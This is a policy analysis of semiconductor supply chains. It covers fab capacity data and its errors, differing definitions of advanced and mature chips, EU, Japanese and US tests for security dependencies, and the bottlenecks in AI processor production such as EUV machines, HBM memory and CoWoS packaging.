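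Analog and mature logic fabs are more flexible. About three-quarters of the fabs that can make mature logic also make something else, and roughly 40% can make both analog and power chips. When demand for one type falls, such a fab can switch some of its production to another. This flexibility also makes it hard to tell whether the world has too much capacity for mature logic, because a fab that seems to have spare capacity may be using it to make power chips.

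This flexibility is easy to overestimate because the OECD counts a fab's entire capacity under every chip type it can make. A fab that can start 40,000 wafers a month and offers both analog chips and specialty memory adds 40,000 to each total, even though it can't start 40,000 of each in the same month. If both types ran short at once, customers for each would be relying on the same spare capacity.

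The OECD concludes that production is hard to move between fabs, and states that a fab optimised for analog or power chips cannot make logic or memory. This seems to contradict its finding that many fabs make several types of chip. Presumably the difference is whether a fab already has the right process. A foundry with qualified processes for both power and logic chips can shift wafer production between them, while one with only a power process would first have to buy equipment and develop a logic process.

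The node alone does not distinguish these foundries. According to the OECD, the Israeli company Tower Semiconductor offers seven process technologies at 180 nm, six at 65 nm and three at 45 nm. A customer looking for a second source at 45 nm therefore has to check that the foundry offers the right process before paying to move the design.

### Where does "advanced" begin?

The United States has about a quarter of the world's advanced logic capacity in the OECD's figures, but none of the foundry capacity at 7 nm and below in the European Commission's figures for 2023.

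The OECD and European Commission counts differ partly because they use different node thresholds. GlobalFoundries makes 12 and 14 nm chips in New York State, which are advanced by the OECD's definition but far too large for the Commission's count. The Commission also counts only foundries, which leaves out the fabs where Intel makes its own processors. The dates differ too. TSMC started making 4 nm chips in Arizona after 2023, and the Commission writes in an annex that the United States has had leading-edge production since 2025, so a figure of zero for American foundry capacity is out of date.

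Even a single process can be hard to classify. In 2021 Intel renamed an improved version of its 10 nm process "Intel 7", arguing that it was comparable to its rivals' 7 nm processes. A fab that uses it could fall on either side of a 7 nm limit, depending on whether the analyst goes by the old name or the new one. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) defines advanced logic as below 10 nm. It puts the US share of that capacity at 0% in 2022 and forecasts 28% for 2032, although Intel was already making Intel 7 chips in the United States in 2022.

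Official definitions of mature chips also differ. The glossary of the Commission's impact assessment defines advanced nodes as 7 nm or below and mature nodes as 28 nm or above, but its annexes also use "advanced" for 16 nm and below and "mature" for 40 nm and above. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 defines "legacy" logic chips as those of the 28 nm generation or older. US export rules from October 2022 treat logic chips as advanced at 16 or 14 nm and below, or at any node if their transistors are not flat.

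| Document | Advanced logic | Mature or legacy logic |
|---|---|---|
| OECD capacity study | Below 20 nm | 20 nm and above |
| European Commission, glossary | 7 nm and below | 28 nm and above |
| European Commission, annexes | 16 nm and below | 40 nm and above |
| US CHIPS and Science Act | No definition used here | 28 nm and above |
| US export rules, 2022 | 16 or 14 nm and below, or transistors that are not flat | No definition used here |

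The OECD and the American export rules class a 14 nm processor as advanced, but under the Commission's glossary it is neither advanced nor mature. GlobalFoundries makes 22 nm chips with flat transistors in Dresden. The OECD would call them mature, while the Commission's glossary and both American laws put them in neither category. TSMC and its European partners plan to make 28 nm chips in the same city, and these count as mature under every definition in the table except the one in the Commission's annexes.

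Some of these differences have good reasons. The CHIPS and Science Act had to define the older chips whose production subsidised companies could still expand in China, while the export rules had to define the newer chips China should not be able to make, so the two limits did not need to meet. For memory, the Commerce Department uses other measures. Its 2023 rules for subsidised companies treat DRAM as legacy if the half-pitch is above 18 nm, and NAND if it has fewer than 128 layers.

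Two definitions in one document are harder to explain. The Commission's annexes cite a report in which the market research company IDC states that all manufacturing in the EU is at 40 nm or above and that none of it is leading-edge. A few pages later, the annexes describe Intel's leading-edge capacity in Ireland. A government that relied on the first passage alone would conclude that it had no advanced fab to protect.

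### Errors in the factory databases

The two commercial providers often disagree about what a company can make, and the company may disagree with both. The OECD compared three lists of the nodes at which Samsung makes logic chips for other companies:

| Source | Samsung's foundry nodes (nm) |
|---|---|
| Samsung's website | 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 14, 28, 70, 90, 130, 180 |
| SEMI | 3, 8, 9, 11, 28 |
| TechInsights, 300 mm fabs only | 3, 5, 10, 14, 20, 28, 40, 65 |

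Only 3 nm and 28 nm appear in all three lists. Some differences may be a matter of naming, and TechInsights would miss any process that Samsung runs only on smaller wafers. But SEMI's list has no 4, 5 or 7 nm process, which an analyst of AI chips would look for. SEMI also leaves out three of the nodes GlobalFoundries offers (28, 55 and 130 nm) and adds two that the company doesn't list (9 and 180 nm). GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nm process in 2018, and the finest node it lists is 12 nm.

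SEMI's database also records only one node for each fab, often the smallest. Suppose a fab starts 10,000 wafers a month at each of 40, 65, 90 and 130 nm. If SEMI records it as a 40 nm fab, the database shows 40,000 wafers at 40 nm, four times the actual number, and none of the fab's wafers at the other three nodes. TechInsights estimates how capacity divides between nodes, but its more detailed database covers only 300 mm fabs. Neither provider reports how many wafers go to each process technology or, in a fab that uses several materials, to each material.

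The OECD sorted 810 production fabs into six chip types, leaving out research and pilot lines. It could not classify another 375 fabs, so nearly a third are missing from the comparison by type. Some of these may make sensors or lasers, which don't fit the six types well, and the databases may lack information on others.

Double counting greatly inflates the totals for the remaining fabs. The six categories add up to 1,263 fabs, but there are only 810 distinct fabs. China's capacity across the categories adds up to 17.8 million wafers a month, whereas SEMI forecast in 2024 that China would have about 10 million in 2025. Adding the categories together is therefore a mistake, as is dividing one category's capacity by a country's total to estimate the share of its industry that makes, say, power chips.

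China's real capacity is probably higher than the OECD's estimate. Chinese companies have little reason to publish details while foreign governments accuse them of building too many fabs, and database providers have sometimes added Chinese investments only after the press reported them. The OECD gives no margins of error because many of the figures are the providers' informed guesses, which have no known spread.

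Most of these faults don't affect the finding that five economies hold 87% of capacity, because the figure includes each fab once and doesn't depend on nodes or chip types. If the databases are missing Chinese fabs, the true share is higher, because China is one of the five.

China's lead in power chips also looks safe. Its recorded capacity is 2.6 times Taiwan's, so Taiwan could be ahead only if its fabs used a much larger share of their capacity for power chips than China's do. China's lead in mature logic is smaller, at 1.7 times, but including any Chinese fabs missing from the data would probably increase it. The order of Taiwan and the United States in analog chips is much less certain, because they are only 10% apart and most analog fabs make other things too. The ranking for specialty memory is even less certain, since only one of the 72 fabs makes only specialty memory.

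South Korea's first place in commodity memory is much more reliable, because most commodity memory fabs make only memory and South Korea's capacity is nearly twice China's. Taiwan's lead in advanced logic is similarly large. The United States' second place is a little less certain. For example, Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, offers processes from 14 to 65 nm, and a database that lists only its smallest node would count all of the fab's capacity as advanced.

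The same fault could affect the finding that 96% of advanced logic fabs make nothing else. A fab that runs both 14 and 28 nm processes would look specialised if the database recorded only the 14 nm one. TechInsights' data may have corrected some of these cases. Even if the figure is too high, a mature fab couldn't start making 5 nm chips, because it would have no EUV machines.

No figure for a single node is reliable enough to use. The OECD says the data do not allow meaningful comparisons at this level, so the government of a car-producing country could not use them to find out how much 28 nm logic capacity exists outside China. Grouping nodes into wider ranges reduces the errors but combines processes that cannot replace one another.

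Governments could sort factories by technology type more accurately if foundries reported how many wafers they can start at each node with each process technology. Foundries know these numbers, and a government would not have to ask many of them, because ten companies hold half of the world's capacity and the 50 largest hold 82%.

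## How do governments decide which dependencies matter for security?

A government would be right to worry about gallium from China before wire-bonding machines from Singapore, which connect chips to their packages. The two dependencies look about equally serious on concentration alone, since Singapore's share of world sales of these machines is about as large as China's share of the EU's gallium imports. Neither supplier would be quick to replace. But a chipmaker uses up its gallium and has to buy more, while a packaging plant can keep using the machines it already owns. China has also restricted gallium exports during a political dispute, whereas Singapore depends largely on trade and has little reason to restrict exports of its machines.

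It also matters who controls the supplier, and more than one government may have power over it. Nexperia has its head office in the Netherlands but a Chinese parent company. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economy minister took the power to block or reverse the company's decisions. Shortly afterwards, China blocked exports of Nexperia's packaged chips. The chips were simple and cheap, but the European Commission cites an estimate of €5 billion in lost output.

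A supplier can also do harm without cutting off supply. A chip could contain a hidden circuit, or built-in software that lets an outsider shut down the equipment around it. A buyer can test gallium for purity but can't easily check the billions of transistors on a chip for tampering. Adding a second supplier, the usual remedy for a shortage, doesn't fix compromised chips already in the power grid, and it gives the buyer another company to vet.

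### Key companies and risk-prone sectors in the EU

Article 36 of the European Commission's 2026 proposal would have member states identify "key market actors", the companies on their territory whose reliable operation is essential to the supply of chips. They would consider four things:

1. how many EU companies rely on the company's product or service;
2. its share of the EU or world market;
3. how much it matters for keeping supply sufficient, given the available alternatives;
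4. how badly a disruption would affect the EU's chip supply chain and the markets that depend on it.

A company can rank high on one of these criteria and low on another. ASML has a very large share of the world market, but it sells most of its machines in Asia, so few European companies buy from it directly. A gas distributor that serves every fab in Dresden may have a tiny share of the world market, yet a fire at its depot could stop those fabs within days. Both companies probably belong on the list. Like Hess and Kleinhans's questions, the criteria have no thresholds or weights, so member states could apply them differently.

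Member states would watch for events that might disrupt the listed companies, and after an alert, national authorities would assess how well prepared those companies were. A foreign chemicals maker with no site in the EU could not be listed, even if many European fabs depended on it. The criteria also do not cover ownership. The Commission could detect a change of owner separately, because its early warning indicators may include acquisitions of key market actors.

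Article 32 covers chip users in "risk-prone" sectors. The Commission could eventually order these users to build up stocks. The proposal's preamble gives two grounds for choosing a sector. One is a link to public security, as in energy, defence or public administration. The other is that chips make up a large share of the final product's value, as in cars, data centres or industrial automation.

The second ground is a poor guide to which shortages would stop production. Nexperia's chips were a negligible part of the price of a car, but carmakers couldn't build cars without them. A better test would be how much production stops for each missing chip, though that is much harder to measure. The Commission would also have to base its decision on evidence, such as a history of repeated disruptions. This requirement protects companies from arbitrary orders, but the most serious threat, a blockade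 of Taiwan, has no such history. The Commission could use other evidence, including what companies disclose after an alert.

The proposal deals with control mainly through its definition of a domestic company. Officials would look at who owns at least half of the company and who influences it in less obvious ways, such as through a right to appoint most of the board. American-owned companies would generally count as domestic because of the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement. Yet the impact assessment cites an American rule on AI chip exports, since withdrawn, as an example of the coercion Europe faces. The rule would have given some member states less access to AI chips than others. A country that signs a procurement agreement opens its public contracts to European bidders, but this is weak evidence that it will never restrict its exports.

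One safeguard covers part of this gap. Projects seeking official status as a "European semiconductor technology initiative", which makes public support easier to get, would have to give an assurance that foreign obligations won't stop them from filling emergency orders for the EU.

The proposal leaves tampering to cybersecurity law. When public authorities ask bidders where their chips come from, the answers would cover security of supply but not cybersecurity risks. A separate proposal to revise the EU's Cybersecurity Act would allow high-risk foreign suppliers to be excluded from tenders for certain critical infrastructure, on technical and non-technical grounds. This division makes some sense, since a supplier can deliver punctually for years and still be untrustworthy. But the two goals can conflict, because a buyer that excludes one of its three suppliers as a cybersecurity risk becomes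 more dependent on the other two.

### Which gaps are worth paying to fill?

The European Commission calls rebuilding the whole value chain in Europe "neither realistic nor desirable", so it has to choose what to subsidise. Its impact assessment tests segments for strategic importance and market opportunity. A segment is strategically important if a disruption would keep Europe from deploying AI infrastructure, or endanger essential services, security or defence. It offers a market opportunity if it is growing quickly enough for European companies to gain from entering it. The Commission concludes that leading-edge manufacturing, advanced packaging and some memory production pass both tests.

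The second test, market opportunity, has little to do with security. Gallium would fail it because the EU buys so little, even though losing the supply could stop production of radio-frequency chips. A growing market helps a subsidised factory survive once the subsidy ends, so growth is worth considering after deciding which inputs are important, but it doesn't justify passing over a small one. The Commission seems to partly accept this, because it also plans to support mature chips for cars and defence.

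The case for market opportunity also relies heavily on the present shortage. The Commission cites a forecast by the consultancy IBS that supply of AI accelerators at 2 nm and below would meet only 72% of demand in the third quarter of 2026 and 84% by the second quarter of 2027. The Commission thinks the shortage will probably persist beyond 2027, but the planned European foundry might begin pilot production between 2030 and 2033, and nobody can say with much confidence whether chips will still be scarce when it opens.

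### The Japanese and American tests

Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 explicitly makes the likelihood of a cut-off one of four conditions for designating a product as critical. All four must hold: (1) people's survival, daily life or economic activity depends on the product; (2) Japan relies too heavily on outside sources, or may come to; (3) outside action could interrupt the supply; and (4) government measures are particularly needed to secure it. Wire-bonding machines might meet the second condition but would probably fail the third.

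Chips were among the first 11 products to qualify. Within that category, Japan's economy ministry supports power chips, microcontrollers and analog chips, as well as equipment, materials and raw materials such as helium. Japan subsidises leading-edge fabs mostly under other legislation. It can therefore make a security case for ordinary chips without showing that they are a growth market.

The American test is much broader. Under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, the Commerce Department considers how much domestic production national defence needs, whether American industry can supply it, and how imports affect that industry. It must also consider the country's economic welfare, including unemployment, lost skills and lost government revenue. In the chip investigation it opened in April 2025, the department also asked about foreign subsidies, the concentration of imports in a few fabs,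 and other countries' ability to restrict exports.

The department could consider so many factors that it could probably have found a threat in most large industries facing foreign competition. In January 2026 President Trump accepted its finding that chip imports threatened national security, but he put a 25% tariff only on a narrow group of advanced processors, including Nvidia's H200. Processors for American data centres and several other domestic uses were exempt, and he left open the possibility of a wider tariff. The first tariff seems to have targeted mainly processors that pass through the United States on their way to China, so it did little about the dependence the investigation had found. A tariff on all chip imports would have raised costs for the American companies that most need them, which shows that a government may not have a useful remedy for a dependence it has identified.

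| Question | EU proposal | Japan, 2022 Act | US, section 232 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What fails if supply stops? | Dependent markets; sectors vital to public security | Survival, daily life or the economy | Defence production and economic welfare |
| Are there alternatives? | Yes, in Article 36 | Yes, as excessive outside dependence | Yes, as domestic capacity |
| Who controls the supplier? | Through the definition of a domestic company | No separate condition | No separate factor in the law |
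| Might someone cut off supply? | No separate criterion | Yes, an explicit condition | A question in the 2025 investigation |
| Could someone tamper with the product? | Left to cybersecurity law | Separate screening of infrastructure equipment | Separate rules, including purchasing bans |

All three handle tampering separately. From December 2027, for example, the American purchasing ban will stop federal agencies from buying certain products that contain chips from the Chinese companies SMIC, CXMT or YMTC.

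### Dependence as leverage

A chokepoint makes its customers vulnerable and gives leverage to whoever controls it. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how this works in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to develop hubs, because newcomers prefer to connect to whatever is already well connected. A government can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and institutions able to use that authority, such as an agency that can order companies to comply. It can gather information from what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or deny others access, which they call the chokepoint effect.

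"Weaponized Interdependence", a 2019 paper by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, mainly examines finance and the internet. In 2012, under American and European pressure, the payment-messaging service SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which then had no comparable network to move to. China's export licensing for gallium lets officials both refuse a shipment and learn who the final customer is.

Banks join the SWIFT payment-messaging network because other banks use it, but chipmakers buy from ASML because nobody else can make the machine. A rival machine would therefore be useful even to its first customer, unlike a payment network with one member. Customers can also stockpile chips and materials, and machines keep working for a while after sales stop. A government that uses a chip chokepoint therefore gives its targets a reason to find a substitute and some time to do so.

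The EU wants more leverage, which it calls "indispensability". All 27 member states have adopted it as a goal for chip policy, alongside prosperity and resilience. The European Commission describes it as keeping Europe's technological lead to "secure critical control points in the global semiconductor value chain". Japan's ruling party had proposed a similar goal, strategic indispensability, in 2020. The Commission's proposal would require subsidised projects to contribute to indispensability, but the term isn't among the 37 defined in Article 2. Officials would have to decide how much the rest of the world must need a product for it to count as indispensable.

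Europe's dominance of the lithography market gives it leverage over its trading partners, but that leverage has limits. The Commission notes that it depends on coordination with the United States, whose technology is in ASML's machines. If Europe refused to sell EUV machines to Taiwan or South Korea, it would also reduce production of the advanced chips it imports from them. Because this would hurt everyone involved, the threat may deter a trading partner from starting a dispute but would be hard to carry out. Leverage also doesn't protect Europe from supply disruptions caused by natural disasters, such as an earthquake in Taiwan.

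### Does Europe need leading-edge chips?

The largest subsidies go to fabs, so the most expensive disagreement over priorities is whether Europe should pay for leading-edge ones. In *The (global) supply chain of Chips, Chips in the European supply chain*, a working paper for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gros (2024) argued that security of supply was a weak reason to do so. He pointed out that Europe makes cars and industrial machinery but hardly any smartphones. Chips for cars have to work from −25°C to 120°C and last 15 to 20 years, and most don't need the smallest transistors.

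His main evidence was a 2022 Commission survey in which companies estimated their demand for chips up to 2024. About three-quarters of that demand was for chips at 65 to 90 nm. Only 43 respondents answered that question, and most replies to the survey came from a few large, established companies. A survey like this is reasonable evidence about existing manufacturers, but it will largely miss companies that don't exist yet and chips that arrive inside imported servers.

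Gros also questioned how much a European fab would help in a crisis. If Taiwan stopped exporting and the price of advanced chips rose sharply, Intel would want to sell chips from a subsidised fab in Germany to the highest bidder, who might not be European. The Commission could order the fab to serve European customers first, but other countries might then withhold inputs it needed, and the United States could intervene because the fab would use American technology. Intel has since cancelled the fab, but the argument applies equally to the foundry the Commission now wants.

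Under the 2026 proposal, the Commission could impose priority orders only as a last resort, at a fair price, and for customers in critical sectors who had tried to protect themselves against a shortage. It could also respond if another government had already put its own customers first. These limits might make retaliation less likely, but they can't rule it out.

Gros would rather support chip design, software, research and the makers of advanced machinery, at a fraction of the cost of fabs. He was surprised that policymakers paid so little attention to the machinery, since Europe's trade surplus in it was larger than its deficit in chips. In practice, his proposal is quite close to a policy of indispensability.

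### How much has AI changed the argument?

One part of Gros's case is out of date. He wrote that chips were "not a growth industry" because sales had stayed at about 0.5% of world GDP for 20 years. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports sales of $796 billion in 2025 and a forecast of $1.51 trillion for 2026. With world output at roughly $120 trillion, sales would rise from about 0.7% to more than 1.2% of GDP in a single year. Chips are now plainly a growth industry, even though much of the increase comes from higher memory prices and the number of chips has grown far less than revenue.

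The claim that Europe hardly needs advanced chips has also weakened. According to the European Commission, data centres, AI and cloud services already account for over 18% of European chip consumption and will reach about 26% by 2030. US-owned companies supply about 96% of the data-centre chips. The Commission also expects that by 2030 European carmakers will need powerful central processors for automated driving in six to eight million cars a year. Gros had foreseen some of this, noting that an electric car with autonomous driving could contain up to $4,000 worth of chips, compared with $300 to $500 in a conventional car. He expected the most sophisticated ones to come from Asia.

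But needing a chip doesn't always mean being in immediate danger without it. A car factory that runs out of controllers stops within days or weeks, while a data centre that can't buy new processors keeps running the ones it has. The damage comes later, as old processors fail and competitors elsewhere install better ones. Because AI is improving so quickly, losing access for two or three years could be very damaging, but Europe would have more time to respond than it had with Nexperia. Companies could also rent computing power abroad, though that would create another dependence.

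The Commission's estimate of future demand is too high. It expects data centres, presumably those in Europe, to require 62 gigawatts by 2036, and assumes one processor for each kilowatt, which gives 62 million processors. But data centres also use power for cooling, memory and networking, and not all of them run AI. The European Parliamentary Research Service, in its appraisal of the impact assessment, notes that the Commission could have given more detail on the limitations of its data.

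Even the full 62 million processors would not fill many fabs. Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which use roughly a kilowatt, contain two large chips each. At about 65 such chips per wafer, 62 million processors would take 1.9 million wafers, ignoring faulty chips. Replacing them every five years would take about 32,000 wafers a month, slightly less than the capacity of Intel's fab at Leixlip. To fill one fab of that size, a European foundry would therefore have to win nearly all of Europe's AI business or find customers elsewhere.

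The first orders would be much smaller. The EU plans up to five AI "gigafactories" of 100 megawatts each, and the Commission suggests reserving 5% of their combined capacity for testing European technology. By the Commission's rule of thumb, that would mean 25,000 processors. If each were as large as Nvidia's Blackwell, the Leixlip fab could start all the wafers for them in less than a day.

Chip design is another obstacle. IBS expects Europe to have only about 4% of new chip designs at 7 nm and below in 2030, so a European foundry would depend mainly on foreign customers. If it made processors for Nvidia, American export rules could still determine who received them. The chips would also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, so the Commission wants to fill those gaps too. That would cost considerably more.

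AI has therefore overturned Gros's premise that Europe has little use for leading-edge chips, but his doubts about a subsidised fab remain more convincing. The strongest argument for building one is that it would insure against losing supply from Taiwan, which makes over 90% of the most advanced logic chips. The Commission estimates that a conflict there would cost around 10% of world GDP, so even an expensive fab could be worth having. But to work as insurance, the fab would need enough ordinary business to stay open until a crisis, and customers whose designs it had qualified beforehand.

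## What does a map of the AI chip supply chain look like?

A data-centre AI processor such as Nvidia's Blackwell combines several chips. A silicon interposer connects two large logic chips with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and these sit on a substrate, a stiff board that carries power and signals between them and the server. To make one, Nvidia needs design software, a foundry, memory makers and a packaging plant. Those suppliers need machines and materials that often come from only one or two companies.

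The European Commission's 2026 impact assessment gives market shares for most of these suppliers. These shares are a convenient place to start, but some are weakly sourced and several have no year. Shares dated June 2026 carry the Commission's publication date, and the figures themselves may be older.

### Design software and processors

*EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) reports that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA together held over 85% of the EDA market in May 2026, compared with the European Commission's figure of 80% for 2025. The gap probably comes from different definitions of the market, since the three had no large rival to take share from. All three, including Siemens EDA, are subject to American law. Replacing them would probably take more than ten years, since China's Empyrean, founded in 2009, still lacks a complete tool set.

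The best available market shares for processor design are indirect. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) how much of the world's supply of key components each chip designer uses. Nvidia's share of HBM consumption rose from roughly 45% in early 2024 to over 75% in late 2025. In a related estimate, Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of HBM by value in 2025. Measuring share by HBM use overstates the position of companies whose chips carry a lot of memory, but all four companies are American, so the share under American law would be about the same on any measure.

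A customer who loses access to Nvidia can turn to AMD or Google, though it will have to adapt its software. It would have far fewer options if it lost access to all American designers, because Huawei has trouble getting enough of its AI processors made, and a new designer would need perhaps two or three years to go from first plans to volume production.

### ASML and the EUV machine

The European Commission's figure of about 92% for European suppliers' market share covers all lithography machines, including the older deep ultraviolet ones that Nikon and Canon of Japan also sell. ASML has a 100% share of the market for the EUV machines needed to make AI processors.

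An EUV lithography machine is hard to copy because EUV light is hard to make and even harder to steer. A laser hits tiny droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second and turns them into a plasma that gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of the lenses found in older machines. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply the mirrors and the laser. ASML makes the light source in San Diego, which is one reason American export law applies to a Dutch machine. ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers didn't start volume production with EUV until about 2019.

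China has the strongest reason to build its own EUV machines. *Semiconductors* (2025), from the American think tank SCSP, calls EUV the key bottleneck to further Chinese progress and says the state has backed a consortium to develop it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Ten years seems a reasonable estimate for a replacement, given how long ASML took to get from prototype to production, although a team that already knows the design works may be faster.

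An AI processor depends on ASML for both its logic and its memory, because memory makers also use ASML's EUV machines to make their newest DRAM. According to Epoch AI, some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's EUV machines to get more memory.

### Mask blanks and photoresist

An EUV photomask is a mirror. It begins as a blank, a glass plate coated with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon that reflect the light. The maskmaker then adds the pattern on top. The coating has to be almost flawless because one defect can appear on every chip the mask prints.

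Two Japanese companies, HOYA and AGC, supply about 93% of EUV mask blanks, according to the European Commission (June 2026). The Commission cites a Yahoo Finance article about ASML's earnings for this number. The two companies are well known to dominate the market, but this evidence doesn't support a figure as exact as 93%. South Korea's S&S Tech has been trying to enter the market for years, so replacing both companies would probably take more than three years.

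A map that covered only finished masks would miss chipmakers' dependence on suppliers of mask blanks. The share of masks made in-house rose from 35% in 2008 to 65% in 2020, as large chipmakers made more of their own. TSMC's mask shop still has to buy blanks, but such a map would show the company as nearly self-sufficient.

Japanese companies hold 90% of the overall photoresist market (June 2026), and their share of EUV photoresist could well be higher. Dongjin Semichem's experience suggests that replacing them would take more than two years.

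### The foundry

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC had about 90% of advanced-node production in 2025. This estimate is more useful for mapping AI processors than the European Commission's figure of 77% for Taiwan in 2023, because it excludes 7 nm and covers only the 3 nm to 5 nm processes that current AI processors use.

The 90% is TSMC's share, however, not Taiwan's, and it includes TSMC's Arizona fab, which made some of the first American Blackwell wafers in 2025. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) puts Taiwan's share of the global foundry market at over 78%, but that figure covers foundry work of every kind, so it doesn't confirm the Commission's 77%. Tung, who is Taiwan's representative in Singapore, wrote the book partly to show how much the world needs Taiwan.

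Samsung and Intel could take over some of TSMC's work once customers had adapted their designs, but neither has nearly enough spare capacity. Building enough would take well over three years.

### High-bandwidth memory

The shares of the three big HBM makers have changed quickly. The table uses revenue figures from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, and the HHI for each quarter is calculated from those figures.

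| | Second quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix (South Korea) | 64% | 50% |
| Samsung (South Korea) | 15% | 33% |
| Micron (United States) | 21% | 18% |
| HHI by company | about 4,760 | about 3,910 |
| HHI by country of headquarters | about 6,680 | about 7,210 |

Samsung gained more market share than SK Hynix lost, so the market became less concentrated by company but more concentrated in South Korea. This is better for Nvidia, which can now make two large suppliers compete for its orders, but slightly worse for a government worried about a war on the Korean peninsula.

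Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung had $8.7 billion of HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and SK Hynix $7.6 billion, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). Bernstein based this on customs data by province, since the two companies ship HBM from different parts of South Korea. The estimate is rough because goods can leave a province in one quarter and count as revenue in another.

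Even SK Hynix, the market leader and the company with the most HBM experience, can have trouble with qualification. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reports that Samsung was the first to complete validation of HBM4, the newest generation, while problems with synchronising signals delayed SK Hynix's mass production by months, to the third quarter. Newcomers should expect longer delays because they have less experience.

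South Korean law applies to both leading suppliers, but so does American law. Epoch AI reports that Samsung shipped an estimated seven million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new American export controls closed most of that market.

### Packaging and its materials

Nearly all leading AI processors outside China use CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), TSMC's process for joining logic chips and memory on an interposer. TSMC's share of CoWoS is 100% almost by definition, because CoWoS is its own product. A broader category would include Intel's packaging technology and the contract packaging companies, which already do some of the steps. But a customer can't move a finished design to Intel without changing the package and qualifying it again, so two years is a fairly optimistic estimate for replacing CoWoS.

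China and Taiwan have 58.2% of the world's contract packaging and test plants, according to a 2025 industry database that the European Commission cites. Most of these plants handle ordinary chips, so counting them gives almost no idea of where AI chips can be packaged. American wafer production can also be misleading. In 2025 TSMC made Blackwell wafers in Arizona and sent them to Taiwan for packaging, so the United States could make the logic chips but not the finished processor.

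Two materials in the substrate each come mainly from one Japanese company. Ajinomoto supplies about 95% of ABF, an insulating film that separates the layers of copper wiring (June 2026). Nittobo makes about 90% of T-glass, a glass-fibre cloth that barely expands when heated and keeps a large package from warping (June 2026).

The European Commission cites only Nittobo's website for these two shares. The website is a reasonable, though self-interested, source for Nittobo's own market, but an odd one for Ajinomoto's. Rival products exist, including a film from Sekisui Chemical. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) offers better evidence that the materials matter. It reported in April that the CoWoS shortage had spread to production equipment, substrates and packaging materials.

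### Other equipment

A fab also needs machines that deposit material on wafers and etch, clean and inspect them. The European Commission puts the US share of this broader market for front-end equipment at about 40%, Japan's at about 28% and South Korea's at about 24% (June 2026). The US share is consistent with the size of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. South Korea's share looks too high, since none of the five largest equipment makers is South Korean.

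These shares make equipment look like the most competitive part of the chain, but only because the category is so broad. Tokyo Electron, for instance, says it supplies all the machines that coat wafers with EUV photoresist and develop it afterwards. A fab that lacked one of these machines couldn't use an etching machine from Lam instead. A government with more time would split this category into a dozen or more.

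### How packaging and memory came to limit output

A packaging plant can't finish a processor that lacks any of its parts, so the scarcest part determines how many processors the industry can ship. Suppose, in round numbers, that a logic wafer yields enough chips for 30 processors, a packaging wafer holds 15 and each processor needs eight HBM stacks. With W logic wafers, P packaging wafers and M stacks:

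processors = the smallest of 30W, 15P and M ÷ 8

10,000 logic wafers are enough for 300,000 processors, 15,000 packaging wafers for 225,000, and 1.6 million memory stacks for 200,000. The industry can therefore make 200,000 processors, and doubling the number of logic wafers wouldn't raise that total.

In late 2024 and early 2025, packaging was the scarcest part. The four big American designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output, according to Epoch AI. TSMC responded by expanding its capacity from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to industry estimates that Epoch AI uses. As packaging became easier to get, HBM became the limit. Newer processors also use much more HBM. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200.

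Logic wafers were also in demand, but AI companies could get more by outbidding other buyers. The four designers used only about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025, and phone and computer chips took much of the rest. HBM and CoWoS have hardly any other users, so AI companies can get much more only if new capacity is built.

This also makes the high shares weaker evidence of a bottleneck than they first seem. If almost nobody else wants HBM, AI designers will use over 90% of it whether it is scarce or plentiful. The stronger evidence is that customers offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, which they would be unlikely to do if they could buy enough memory.

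By April 2026 all three parts were scarce. TrendForce described 3 nm wafers as fiercely contested, and Nvidia's next processor, Rubin, also needs the 3 nm process.

Designers can also change which step limits output by changing the product. SK Hynix said in October 2026 that some customers were choosing stacks of eight memory chips over stacks of twelve so that they could build more processors (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). In the example above, the chips in 1.6 million twelve-layer stacks would make 2.4 million eight-layer stacks, enough for 300,000 processors. Packaging would then limit output to 225,000. Each processor would have a third less memory unless each chip held more, as SK Hynix expects in the next generation.

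### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

By October 2025 SK Hynix had sold all its 2026 output, and executives from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were travelling to South Korea to ask for supplies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). OpenAI had just signed a letter of intent for its Stargate data centres. SK Hynix said the request came to more than twice the world's HBM capacity, measured in wafers, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). A letter of intent is not an order, but other customers could see how much demand they might have to compete with.

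Ordinary memory also became scarce, because memory makers prioritized HBM and server memory. Micron has said that HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary DRAM for the same number of bits. Each wafer moved to HBM therefore removes more memory from the rest of the market than it adds to AI processors.

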